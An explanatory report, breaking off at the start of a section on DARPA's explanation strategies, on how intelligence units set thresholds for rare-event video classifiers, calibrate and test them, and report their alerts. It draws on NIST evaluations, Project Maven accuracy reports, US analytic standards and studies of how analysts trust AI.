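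The system may still be well worth having if only 8% of its alerts are correct. Without it, an analyst would need more than 3,300 hours to watch all 100,000 clips at two minutes each, and would find one event per thousand clips instead of one in twelve.

Real systems have had the same problem. *TRECVID 2011* (Over, Awad and colleagues, 2012) reports results for 32,062 internet clips, with each event shown in between 80 and 187 of them. The median false alarm rate ranged from 0.95% for repairing an appliance to 2.6% for making a sandwich, or roughly 300 to 830 wrongly flagged clips per event. A system with a typical false alarm rate would therefore have raised more false alarms than true alerts, even if it had found every clip that showed the event.

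### Weighing false alarms against misses

Let p be the probability that a clip contains the event. If the unit raises an alert, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost of a miss is p × C_miss. An alert is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 80 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/81, or about 1.2%. The unit should then show analysts even clips that almost certainly don't contain the event. A false alarm takes two minutes of an analyst's time, so treating a miss as 80 times worse means the unit is willing to spend up to about two hours and 40 minutes of that time to find one more event.

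The formula leaves out the two minutes that analysts spend on each correct alert. Including them raises the threshold only slightly, to 1/80. More seriously, the formula doesn't account for how much time analysts have. If the unit has one analyst with six hours to spare, she can check 180 clips. She should get the 180 with the highest probabilities, even if a thousand clips are above the threshold.

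### Turning scores into probabilities

The formula works only with calibrated probabilities. The invented unit set a threshold of 0.6 for its fused scores but has not yet calibrated them.

To find out what the scores mean, the unit can group the clips into score bands, have people label clips from each band and count how many contain the event. The table gives invented figures for the whole collection. A real unit would estimate them from a sample of each band, using clips kept out of training.

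| Fused score | Clips | Clips with the event | Share with the event | Checking time per event found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 3 minutes |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 139 | 25 | 18% | 11 minutes |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 33 minutes |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 600 | 12 | 2% | 100 minutes |
| Below 0.6 | 98,911 | 10 | 0.01% | 330 hours |

These scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since a clip that scores 0.65 has about a 2% chance of containing the event. But they rank clips well, because the share of clips that contain the event rises steadily with the score.

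The threshold of 0.6 also happens to keep checking time within the unit's limit. Clips in the band just above it take 100 minutes of checking per event, and the unit is willing to spend 160. This band matters more for setting the threshold than the average over all alerts, which is only 24 minutes per event and might lead a manager to lower the threshold much too far.

The unit should draw its sample separately from each band, because 1,000 clips chosen at random would contain only one event on average. It can then fit a curve that converts each score to the observed share of events. Common choices are an S-shaped logistic curve and a stepped curve that never goes down. Either curve corrects the probabilities but can't make the classifier better at telling loading from other activities.

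Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. For each band k, they take the difference between the average score and the observed share of events, weight it by the band's share of the clips and add up the results:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |average scoreₖ − observed shareₖ|

This number can be misleading for rare events. Almost 99% of the invented clips score below 0.6, so a system could have a very low overall error and still be badly wrong about every clip that reaches an analyst.

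Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the unit trained and calibrated another classifier on a set where half the clips showed loading, and this classifier gives a new clip a probability of 0.9. At the training set's base rate, that means odds of 9 to 1. Loading is 999 times rarer relative to other clips in the archive, so the odds there are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This is below the 1.2% threshold, so the analyst would not see the clip. The correction assumes that loading looks the same in both collections and that only its frequency differs.

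### Why a threshold for sorting can't justify a strike

A threshold of 1.2% is reasonable only if someone looks at each clip. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes an officer who described rapidly approving the system's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the invented unit's analysts worked like that, its reports would contain 999 loading events that never happened.

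For a strike, a false alarm may be much worse than a miss. If it is 80 times as bad, the threshold becomes 80/81, or about 98.8%. Every band in the invented table falls well below that. An alert from the sorting system means only that a clip was worth two minutes of someone's time, even if the clip appears in a commander's display with a box around the truck.

Raising the threshold to 98.8% wouldn't solve the problem, partly because it is hard to show that a classifier is right that often. The invented unit would need about 240 correct alerts in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.2%, and the test would have to resemble the conditions of the strike. The unit has only 50 clips in its top band, and 15 of those are false alarms.

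The probability also refers only to the category that the classifier learned. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that a survivor says it was carrying farm workers. The detection was correct, but detecting a vehicle does not show that it is a threat.

Detectors used in the same operation may need very different thresholds. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team tested Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. A bystander detector should have a very low threshold, because a false alarm causes a short delay while a miss may kill someone. A detector that helps to confirm the target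 needs a very high threshold.

The formula also requires the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss to be measured in the same unit. This is easy when both are measured in analysts' minutes, but there is no agreed way to weigh a wasted hour against an ammunition truck that gets away or a dead farm worker. The formula can still reveal a judgement that someone has already made. A person who is willing to act once the probability reaches t is treating a false alarm as t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. Someone with a threshold of 90% is therefore treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, and may not want to defend that ratio once they see it.

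Errors also often share a cause. Suppose 100 alerts each have a 98.8% chance of being right. On average about one is wrong, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more alerts are wrong is less than one in a million. But if all 100 depend on the same assumption, such as that a certain shape is a missile canister, there may be a 1.2% chance that every alert is wrong. For the same reason, several alerts from one classifier about one depot do not independently confirm each other.

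### How NIST put costs into its tests

NIST had to score event detectors without knowing who would use them or what errors would cost those users. It therefore made assumptions and published them. For the 2010 pilot of the multimedia evaluation, Over, Awad and colleagues (2011), in *TRECVID 2010*, give the cost of a miss as 80, the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the assumed base rate as 0.001, the same values as in the invented search. The measure is the normalised detection cost:

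NDC = [C_miss × P_miss × P_target + C_FA × P_FA × (1 − P_target)] / min[C_miss × P_target, C_FA × (1 − P_target)]

P_miss is the share of events missed, P_FA is the share of clips without the event that are wrongly flagged, and P_target is the assumed share of clips that contain the event. The denominator is the cost of flagging nothing or the cost of flagging everything, whichever is lower. With NIST's values, the expression reduces to about P_miss + 12.5 × P_FA.

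A perfect system scores 0, and a system that never raises an alert scores 1. The invented classifier would score about 0.22. A system that found every event but flagged 8% of the other clips would also score about 1. In 2011 the median system scored 1.064 for the event "working on a sewing project", slightly worse than never raising an alert, even with the threshold set where NIST's weights balanced the two kinds of error.

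Each event appeared in about 50 of the pilot's 1,742 test clips, or nearly 3%. NIST assumed a base rate of 0.1% instead, so that false alarms counted as heavily as they would in a collection where the event was much rarer. The invented unit could use the same simple method to make a small test set more realistic.

Continuous surveillance video needs a different measure because it has no fixed number of clips without the event. NIST counted false alarms per camera-hour instead:

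NDCR = P_miss + β × R_FA, where β = C_FA / (C_miss × R_target)

Here R_FA is false alarms per hour and R_target is the assumed number of events per hour. NIST gave a miss a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1, and assumed 20 events an hour. These values give a β of 0.005, although Over and colleagues print 0.05, apparently by mistake. With β at 0.005, 200 false alarms an hour count as much as missing every event.

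The assumed rate of 20 events an hour matched few of the events. *Event Detection in Airport Surveillance*, by Ajot, Fiscus and colleagues, lists the rates in the 2008 test, which used the same values. People pointed at something about 45 times an hour, but someone waited at a lift without getting in only about once every nine hours. For that event, a system with ten false alarms an hour would raise about 90 of them for every real instance, yet NIST's measure would add a penalty of only 0.05. Ajot and colleagues said the values represented a "surrogate application", because nobody knew the real requirements.

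NIST's copy detection task, which involved finding reused pieces of video, had two sets of penalties for errors. In the "balanced" profile, a false alarm carried the same penalty as a miss. In the "no false alarms" profile, it carried 1,000 times the penalty of a miss, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 99.9%. NIST also assumed that copies were very rare, at 0.005 an hour, so one false alarm in the second profile was penalized more than 100 times as heavily as missing every copy.

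Teams had to choose their own thresholds for each profile. NIST calculated the cost at the chosen threshold and at the best possible one, and the difference showed how much worse the team's choice was. In 2010, Over and colleagues called finding the best threshold "still a major hurdle". Among the ten best runs, the typical difference was much larger in the profile that allowed almost no false alarms. A likely reason is that a very high threshold depends on a few extreme scores, and teams have few examples to help them interpret those scores.

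The later tests on extended video averaged the misses over a range of false alarm levels instead of using a single cost ratio. This is fairer when users' needs differ, but users still have to choose the threshold themselves. NIST (2019) also allowed scores on any scale, provided that higher scores meant greater confidence. A user who adopts such a system has to calibrate its scores before the cost formula is useful.

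### How accurate Maven's detectors have been

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are scattered, and few include both missed objects and false detections. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials in December 2017. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it.

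These accounts could both be true. A detector might find 80% of the vehicles in a video even if most of its detections are wrong, just as the invented classifier finds 90% of the events even though 92% of its alerts are false. But neither source defines its figure well enough to show whether that was the case here. Early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

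In the best-known comparison with people, reported by Manson for Bloomberg in February 2024, human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. The corps had been testing the system since at least 2020, when, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. The comparison doesn't include speed, or how often the analysts or the software reported a tank that wasn't there.

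Comparisons like this are rare. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also thought it was unfair to compare algorithms with people, since algorithms could search areas that no person would have time to look at. People are also an imperfect standard. In the 2008 airport test, Ajot and colleagues had six people independently label the same excerpts, and for some events each additional person found instances that the others had missed.

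The models performed much worse in unfamiliar places. *Point, click, destroy* gives a success rate of 70% for models in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, Manson said, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were useless for assessing damage. The scores began to recover after the team collected new images and had the models retrained.

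Long after the US military began using Maven in Ukraine, the system still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 incorrect detections across 100 square kilometres. If that area contained 20 tanks and the software found all of them, about 2% of its detections would be correct.

These figures are for models that are probably several generations old. Current ones may be much better, but CSIS gives no accuracy rate for them. The most recent assessment concerns ship recognition. The military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels in 2023 and has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said that accuracy in this area was still "not where anyone would want it to be".

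### How drift appears in the figures

The failures in the Philippines and Ukraine are examples of drift, because the pictures changed while the models stayed the same. Different changes leave different traces in a unit's records, and the table lists the traces the invented unit would probably see.

| Change | Example | Likely trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | The unit starts to search footage from a forest depot | Scores and alerts differ between the new depot and the old ones from the first day |
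| Weather | Snow covers the trucks, or dust covers the lens | Performance falls on certain days or at one camera, then recovers |
| Sensor | A new camera has a different resolution or angle | A sudden shift in all categories on the day of installation |
| Equipment | The opponent brings in a new type of truck | Misses rise for one type of vehicle and stay level for others |
| Camouflage | Soldiers load trucks under cover | Fewer alerts, while other sources still report deliveries |
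| Base rate | The depot becomes less busy | A smaller share of alerts is right, though the classifier works as well as before |

People can easily mistake a change in the base rate for a failure of the model. If the number of loading events in the invented collection falls from 100 to 20, the classifier produces 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The share of correct alerts drops from 8.3% to 1.8%, even though neither error rate has changed.

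The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose snow reduces the share of events that the classifier finds from 90% to 30%. Analysts confirm 30 loading events instead of 90 and may conclude that the depots have become quieter. The records would look almost the same if there had been only 33 events and the classifier had found 90% of them. Checking alerts more carefully cannot distinguish the two situations, because the missing events are in clips that nobody opened.

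Sampling the unopened clips at random is an inefficient way to find missed events. In the snow example, the nearly 99,000 unopened clips contain only 70 events, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain one or none. Finding ten events this way would take more than 450 hours. Checking clips just below the threshold and looking up events known from other sources is more efficient. If a delivery record shows that a truck left the depot full on Tuesday, someone can check whether Tuesday's footage raised an alert. The unit should also keep a labelled test set for each kind of terrain and weather and run the classifier on it after every change.

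Deliberate deception is harder to measure than ordinary drift, such as the arrival of snow, because an opponent who learns what the classifier misses can make those conditions more common. Concealment produces misses, and decoys produce false alarms. Both the error rate measured on ordinary footage and the calibrated probabilities may then be far too optimistic. A sudden disagreement between media is a useful warning, for example when radio traffic about deliveries continues but the video alerts stop.

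### Retraining or withdrawing a model

The invented unit should decide what level of performance is unacceptable before it starts using a model, while nobody depends on it. For sorting, the limit could be a score of 1 on NIST's cost measure, because above that the unit would do better without alerts. In the snow example, where the model misses 70% of events and false alarms stay at 1%, the score is about 0.82 and the model is still worth using. If false alarms also rise to 3%, the score reaches 1.07 and the unit should switch the model off.

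The highest acceptable miss rate depends on how people use the results. A model that misses 70% of events can still help analysts find some of the other 30%. But it can't support a report that no loading took place, and the unit should stop using it for that purpose as soon as it suspects the model misses too many events, without waiting for an exact miss rate.

Retraining takes time and new labelled examples. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Labelling is expensive, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a $700 million contract for it. In Ukraine, the Maven team had the companies that supplied its algorithms retrain them using satellite images of Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv. Manson pointed out that such delays matter most in the opening days of a war, when commanders most want the speed that AI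 is supposed to provide.

After retraining, the unit has to calibrate the model again and choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.6 may no longer correspond to the same probability. It should also repeat the tests for the old conditions, since a model retrained to find trucks in snow may have become worse at finding them in the desert. Keeping a separate model for each environment avoids this, but then someone has to choose the right one. The Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

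Retraining won't fix problems in the sensor. Manson described boats with a single camera, where one drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt target tracking. More training images can't restore the part of the picture that the drop blocks, but a second lens might capture it.

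## What an analyst must know before relying on a result

After the invented unit has calibrated its scores and set a threshold, an analyst opens one of the 1,089 alerts. An alert picked at random has an 8.3% chance of being right. To estimate the chance for this alert more accurately, she has to learn something about the clip or about how the system has performed on similar clips.

The difficulties in DARPA's 2016 call arise when analysts decide whether to rely on a result. Analysts have to weed out false alarms, notice drift, judge whether an item supports or contradicts a hypothesis, and choose what to pursue or report. These tasks require different information, some of which doesn't come from the model.

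### What would help with each difficulty

The quickest way to reject a false alarm is to look at the evidence in the clip. If the display marks the three seconds and the part of the picture that raised the score, the analyst can go straight to them. If this cut each check from two minutes to 30 seconds, the unit would get through its alerts in about 9 hours instead of 36.

She also needs to know why the system classified the event as "loading" rather than the nearest alternative. An arrow showing which way the crates moved would be more useful than an outline around them, because the same outline would fit soldiers who are unloading the truck or standing beside it.

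An analyst cannot detect drift from a single alert. The analyst needs the system's record on similar items, such as the share of alerts that people confirmed at the same depot, in snow, since the last retraining. Deciding what counts as similar is hard, because a record for all depots may hide a failure at one of them, while a record for one depot at dusk in snow may consist of four clips. The display should therefore show how many items each success rate is based on.

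Knowing how training produced an error may also help an analyst anticipate where else the system will repeat it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) discusses a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image mattered and how the training led to the mistake.

To judge a hypothesis, such as that a brigade is about to move, an analyst needs information about the depot rather than the classifier. In the invented unit's records, soldiers loaded trucks on nine of the ten days before past moves and on eight of ten ordinary days. Loading is only about 1.1 times as likely before a move, so even a certain detection is very weak evidence. If soldiers had loaded trucks on only one of ten ordinary days, loading would be nine times as likely before a move, and the same detection would be much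 stronger evidence.

Provenance matters most when the analyst decides what to pursue or report. Pursuing an item may require a drone flight or an afternoon of a colleague's time, so she should first find out which source could settle the question. Before reporting it, she needs to know who filmed the clip and when, where any intercepted message came from, and which version of the model produced the score. The unit may later retrain the model, and without the version number nobody can reproduce the result.

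### What working analysts ask for

In a few small studies, researchers have asked analysts what they need to know before relying on a result. Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten intelligence analysts with government and military experience before building *SmartBook*, a tool that drafts situation reports from news articles. Eight of them judged AI by much the same standard as a colleague, considering whether it gave dependable information, showed its reasoning and relied on facts they could verify. In design sessions with the same ten, participants asked for sources they could trace.

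They disagreed about how much control they wanted. Four wanted to influence everything from the choice of sources to the report's narrative, while the other six were content to review the draft as they would a junior colleague's work. An analyst who sees only the draft depends heavily on its references, which were the weak point. When an expert analyst edited the tool's summaries to an acceptable standard, she or he removed less than 2.5% of the text, and most of the work was adding evidence.

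Senior readers of intelligence were more demanding. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The study included interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, followed by an exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise used fictitious classifier outputs in a scenario about election security.

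The 16 officials scrutinised these outputs much more closely than is usual for other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from other sources. Only a minority wanted technical details such as how the model had been trained and tested. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to establish its cause. They thought an AI result could prompt an investigation but did not by itself justify high-stakes action.

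Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them. The exercise also concerned strategic decisions, where officials have time to ask questions. That is quite different from the situation of the officer who recalled accepting Maven's conclusions one after another.

Analysts in related professions make similar requests. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where staff investigate signs of computer intrusion. One analyst said they would trust the assistant more if they could see the "pathway" to its conclusion. Yet this analyst and two others had come to rely on it anyway, and when it went offline for maintenance, they asked when it would be back.

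Observing how analysts work gives better evidence of what they need than asking them. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of analysts who look for crimes that the same offender may have committed. The analysts paid attention to the features behind the AI's suggestions, but they also frequently checked those suggestions with their traditional, non-AI methods.

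Most of these requests concern sources and corroboration, and few concern how the model works internally. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports that an earlier study by the centre where Hughes works found that technical explanations tended to focus on mathematics instead. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory write that it remains unclear how analysts use the uncertainty estimates of large AI models, or whether such estimates change how far analysts rely on the models.

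### A bare score against US analytic standards

Analytic products across the US intelligence community must also meet the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Later amendments kept the directive's basic requirements and added annual training for analysts.

A classifier's score is not an analytic product, so the directive doesn't apply to it directly. But a report that relies on the score has to meet the directive's standards, even if the analyst writes only "vehicle loading, 0.93".

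| Subject | What the directive requires | What "vehicle loading, 0.93" leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The sources and methods behind a judgement, and what affects their quality, such as accuracy, age and possible deception | Where the clip came from, which media went into the score and how often the model is wrong |
| Uncertainty | How likely the event is, how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement, and the causes of uncertainty | Whether 0.93 is a calibrated probability, and why any doubt remains |
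| Assumptions | A clear separation of intelligence from assumptions and judgements, and the consequences if an assumption is wrong | The unit's definition of loading, and the assumption that this depot resembles those in the training clips |
| Alternatives | An assessment of other plausible explanations | Whether the soldiers might be unloading or washing the truck |

The directive also defines the words for probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Of the invented clips with scores above 0.9, 70% show loading, so the correct term for a clip that scores 0.93 is "likely". An analyst who read the score as a probability would call it "very likely". The error is much larger for a score of 0.65. Only 2% of clips in that band contain the event, which is "almost no chance", but the analyst would call it "likely".

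Under the directive, likelihood and confidence are separate, and analysts may not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. The 70% figure, for example, comes from only 50 clips, 35 of which show loading. If these clips are a fair sample of future ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If the figure came from 5,000 clips, the screen would still show 70%, but the analyst could be much more confident in it.

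Reports must also explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, which is easy to overlook when software changes. If the unit retrains its model on Monday and reports twice as many loading events on Tuesday, readers need to know about the retraining before they conclude that the depot has become busier.

*Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019) applies the directive to AI and proposes a standard sentence that gives the result, its probability and its sources. Developers would also supply information on how they collected and labelled the training data, and on which data most influenced the prediction. For the invented clip, an adequate report might read:

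> Soldiers very likely loaded at least one truck at the northern depot at dusk on Tuesday. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because it depends on one drone clip filmed in poor light. A classifier selected the clip and an analyst then watched it. The soldiers may instead have been unloading the truck. Footage of the truck leaving empty would support that.

The report is longer than the score, but a reader can dispute it. Hughes and colleagues propose shortening the technical part in stages for British officials. Analysts would receive the error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. They would summarise these as the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then as a single rating of statistical confidence. One interviewee thought a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. But a single rating can't show whether two results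 depend on the same recording, so analysts need to keep the details. Hughes and colleagues recommend giving them to readers on request.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a separate microphone at the depot gate feeds its own sound detector. The microphone has to be separate because the invented unit's fused score already uses each clip's soundtrack, and a second classifier run on that soundtrack would partly count the same noise twice.

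The detector responds to half of the loading events and to 5% of the other clips. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first system, it responds to 45 of the 90 true alerts and about 50 of the 999 false alarms. When both systems indicate loading, they are therefore right in 45 of about 95 cases, or about 47% of the time.

The general rule uses odds:

new odds = old odds × P(second result | event, first result) / P(second result | no event, first result)

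Here the old odds are 90 to 999. Multiplying by 10 gives 900 to 999, again about 47%.

Suppose instead that the second result comes from the clip's caption. Captioning software wrote the caption from the same pictures, and a text classifier labelled it "loading". If the first system mistakes soldiers washing a truck for soldiers loading one, the captioning software may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, it describes loading in all 1,089 clips, whether or not any occurs. The two probabilities in the rule are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the chance remains 8.3%.

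A display that shows only "sensor 1: loading" and "sensor 2: loading" doesn't distinguish the microphone from the caption. An analyst who treats the caption as independent arrives at 47%, which is "roughly even chance" on the US directive's scale instead of "very unlikely". If a language model then summarises the caption and she counts the summary as new evidence that raises the odds another tenfold, she reaches 90%, or "very likely", even though all the evidence comes from one clip that may show soldiers washing a truck.

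Many real cases fall between these two. The first system's false alarms may mostly show trucks with their engines running, and engine noise may also set off the sound detector. If the sound detector responds to 20% of those false alarms instead of 5%, agreement between the systems raises the chance to only about 18%. The unit has to test the sound detector on the first system's false alarms to find this out, because the detector's error rate over all clips doesn't show it.

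A detector's failure to respond is also evidence. With the original 5% rate, the chance falls from 8.3% to about 4.5% if the microphone was working and the sound detector did not respond. A display that lists only the detectors that agree makes alerts look stronger than they are.

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways this problem can grow. One model's output may become another's input, so an early error passes through the whole chain. A biased model may also influence what an agency collects, then give higher confidence scores to its predictions on the biased new data. In the invented case, the unit might send more drones to the depot with the most alerts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, another 10,000 clips would add about 100 false alarms, even if nobody loaded a truck there all month.

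*Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) discusses several cases in which a user's trust in an AI system depended on how other people interacted with it. If three analysts accept an alert because each has seen the others accept it, their agreement adds nothing to the original evidence.

The unit should log which original recordings each result depends on. Two results from the same clip should count as one until someone has measured how far their errors overlap. The US intelligence community's directive on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Little tracing may be possible when a large model combines the media internally, but the unit can at least record which files it gave the model.

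### Whether the recording is genuine

A classifier can correctly identify the event shown in an image even if the image is fake and the event never happened. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an AI-generated image on social media showed a railway bridge in Lancaster with severe damage. Network Rail halted services until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 trains. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to introduce a test of how well analysts recognise such images.

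Software is of limited help in detecting fakes. On a benchmark of fakes collected from the internet, leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77. The F1 score combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of fakes found, and a perfect detector scores 1. Social media sites routinely compress, crop and resize pictures, which also makes detectors less accurate. Detectors trained on images from one kind of generator often miss images from another.

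In the experiment, 32 US government intelligence analysts each judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class and then judged 40 more. The class covered mistakes that image generators make, such as deformed hands, garbled text and shadows that fall the wrong way. Half the analysts saw one set first and half saw the other, so the researchers could compare answers on the same images with and without training. Overall accuracy rose 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%.

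Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7 points), but the direction is encouraging. In an earlier study of face portraits, cited by Kamali and colleagues, training improved the detection of fakes by nearly 20 points but made people 5 points worse at recognising real faces, and an analyst who becomes too suspicious will discard genuine evidence.

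Even after the class, the analysts misjudged one image in five. The test included no video or sound, and its images all showed people, from portraits to group scenes. Analysts can't check hands or teeth in footage of trucks filmed from several kilometres up. The class also relied on visible mistakes made by particular generators, and newer generators may not make them.

For the invented unit, knowing where a clip came from is probably more useful than studying its pixels. Footage sent straight from the unit's own drone to its server needs less checking than a clip from a social media account. If the camera adds a digital signature, the unit can check that nobody has altered the file since. But soldiers can load empty crates to mislead anyone watching the drone footage, and someone can post a genuine clip from last winter as if it were new. To detect such deception, the analyst has to compare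 the weather and shadows with the claimed date, search for earlier copies and look for other sources on the same event.

### Labels on machine-written intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency labels products that software has made without human involvement "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, as the agency's director, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed this information to assess the risk and ask further questions. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, software fills in the label for each product, including whether a machine analysed the image or only distributed the result.

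If a person analysed the image and software sent out the product, the reader can treat the judgement like any other. If software analysed the image, the reader needs to know how often the software is wrong. The parts of the label that Whitworth described did not include an error rate, and the agency has not published the template.

The intelligence community's AI directive now requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. It allows exceptions for operational reasons, security and the protection of sources and methods. Staff must also be able to challenge and reject the system's findings when appropriate, which is difficult if they don't know that a finding came from a machine.

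It isn't obvious what counts as substantial influence. In the invented unit, a classifier selects clips, and an analyst watches them and writes the report herself. If she reports one loading event that she saw in a clip, the classifier's part hardly matters. But if she reports that soldiers loaded 12 trucks that week, the reader may assume that somebody looked for every truck loaded, although nobody opened the clips with low scores. The reader then needs to know how the unit selected the clips.

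Too much detail may be unhelpful as well. Participants in Hughes and colleagues' study generally thought that in most cases a report for senior officials need only state that analysts had used AI, since the analyst remained responsible for allowing for its errors. There was also a concern that details about a tool could lead officials to give its results more weight than other evidence. The 16 officials in the exercise reacted the opposite way, so it is hard to predict which way a label will influence readers.

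A label also has to stay with any sentence copied from a machine-written product. Otherwise, the next analyst may treat the sentence as a human judgement that independently confirms the machine's. Citations reduce this risk. Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed a standard on 2 December 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI. The standard set the first citation requirements for machine learning, computer vision and generative AI, according to a summary by Pangea Research.

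### The case for using a tested system without explanations

People rely on many instruments they couldn't explain. Analysts use satellite radar images without understanding the signal processing behind them, and trust the images because engineers have tested and calibrated the radar. If a classifier has been right in 95% of several thousand tests under the conditions in which a unit uses it, that record is direct evidence of how likely its next result is to be right, while an explanation of how it reached the result is at best indirect evidence.

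Human experts also make judgements they can't immediately explain. An experienced imagery analyst may recognise a missile launcher at once and find the reasons afterwards. As Sheh and Monteath point out, much human decision-making is not conscious. If the most accurate models are also the least explainable, as DARPA assumed, a unit that insists on an explainable model may miss more events. Checking every result by hand can also use up the time the system was supposed to save.

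Explanations can also mislead. Sheh and Monteath argue that many accounts are consistent with any one decision but only one matches the process that produced it, and users may be unable to tell which kind they have received. Suppose the invented system draws a convincing outline around crates for 90% of its true alerts and 90% of its false alarms. The chance that an alert is right stays at 8.3% when the outline appears, even if the analyst feels surer. If the outline appeared with only 30% of the false alarms, it would raise that chance to about 21%. An explanation should therefore be tested like a second sensor, by checking whether it differs between true and false alerts.

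This argument is correct about systems used under the conditions in which they were tested, but military systems are often used under other conditions. DARPA noted that autonomous systems often operate in conditions their designers had not specified, and CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Maven's models did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine learning models became less accurate over time.

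Classifiers and instruments can both fail in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers usually know which conditions affect an instrument, so a pilot knows to reset a barometric altimeter when the air pressure changes. There is no comparable list of conditions for a classifier trained on video. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues that complex AI systems are unusually hard to test because their decisions depend on context and on thousands or even millions of factors. Some image classifiers give different answers for pictures that people can't tell apart.

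A good test result is evidence about a new clip only if the clip resembles the test clips in the ways that affect the classifier. To judge that, the analyst needs some idea of what the classifier uses. The invented classifier, for example, learned to recognise the loading bay. A faithful explanation would mark the bay instead of the crates, which would give the unit a reason to distrust the system in the forest before it made any mistakes there. A test at a forest depot would also reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to run one. The opponent also has a reason to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

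An analyst can still reasonably do without explanations when conditions are stable, the unit keeps measuring the error rate, and errors do little harm or are quickly noticed. Counting vehicles in images of the same car park from the same satellite is one example. Participants in the study by Hughes and colleagues accepted that opaque systems might be valuable early in the process, as long as interpretable evidence supported the results before anyone based a high-stakes decision on them.

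An analyst who can check an event herself has little need to know why the classifier chose it. If a clip is clear and takes two minutes to watch, she can see whether soldiers are loading a truck. She can't do this with a pattern that software has found across 10,000 detections. Before reporting such a pattern, she needs either an explanation she can test against the recordings or evidence from a source the software did not use.

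## How explanations of a classification are produced and checked

Most methods of explaining a classifier's result approximate how the classifier reached it. A heat map that highlights a truck, or a written explanation that mentions crates, may show what raised the score or may only appear to. An analyst can't tell which by looking at the explanation, so someone has to test the method before she relies on it.

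### DARPA's three strategies

Gunning and Aha name the three approaches that DARPA funded "deep explanation", "interpretable models" and "model induction".

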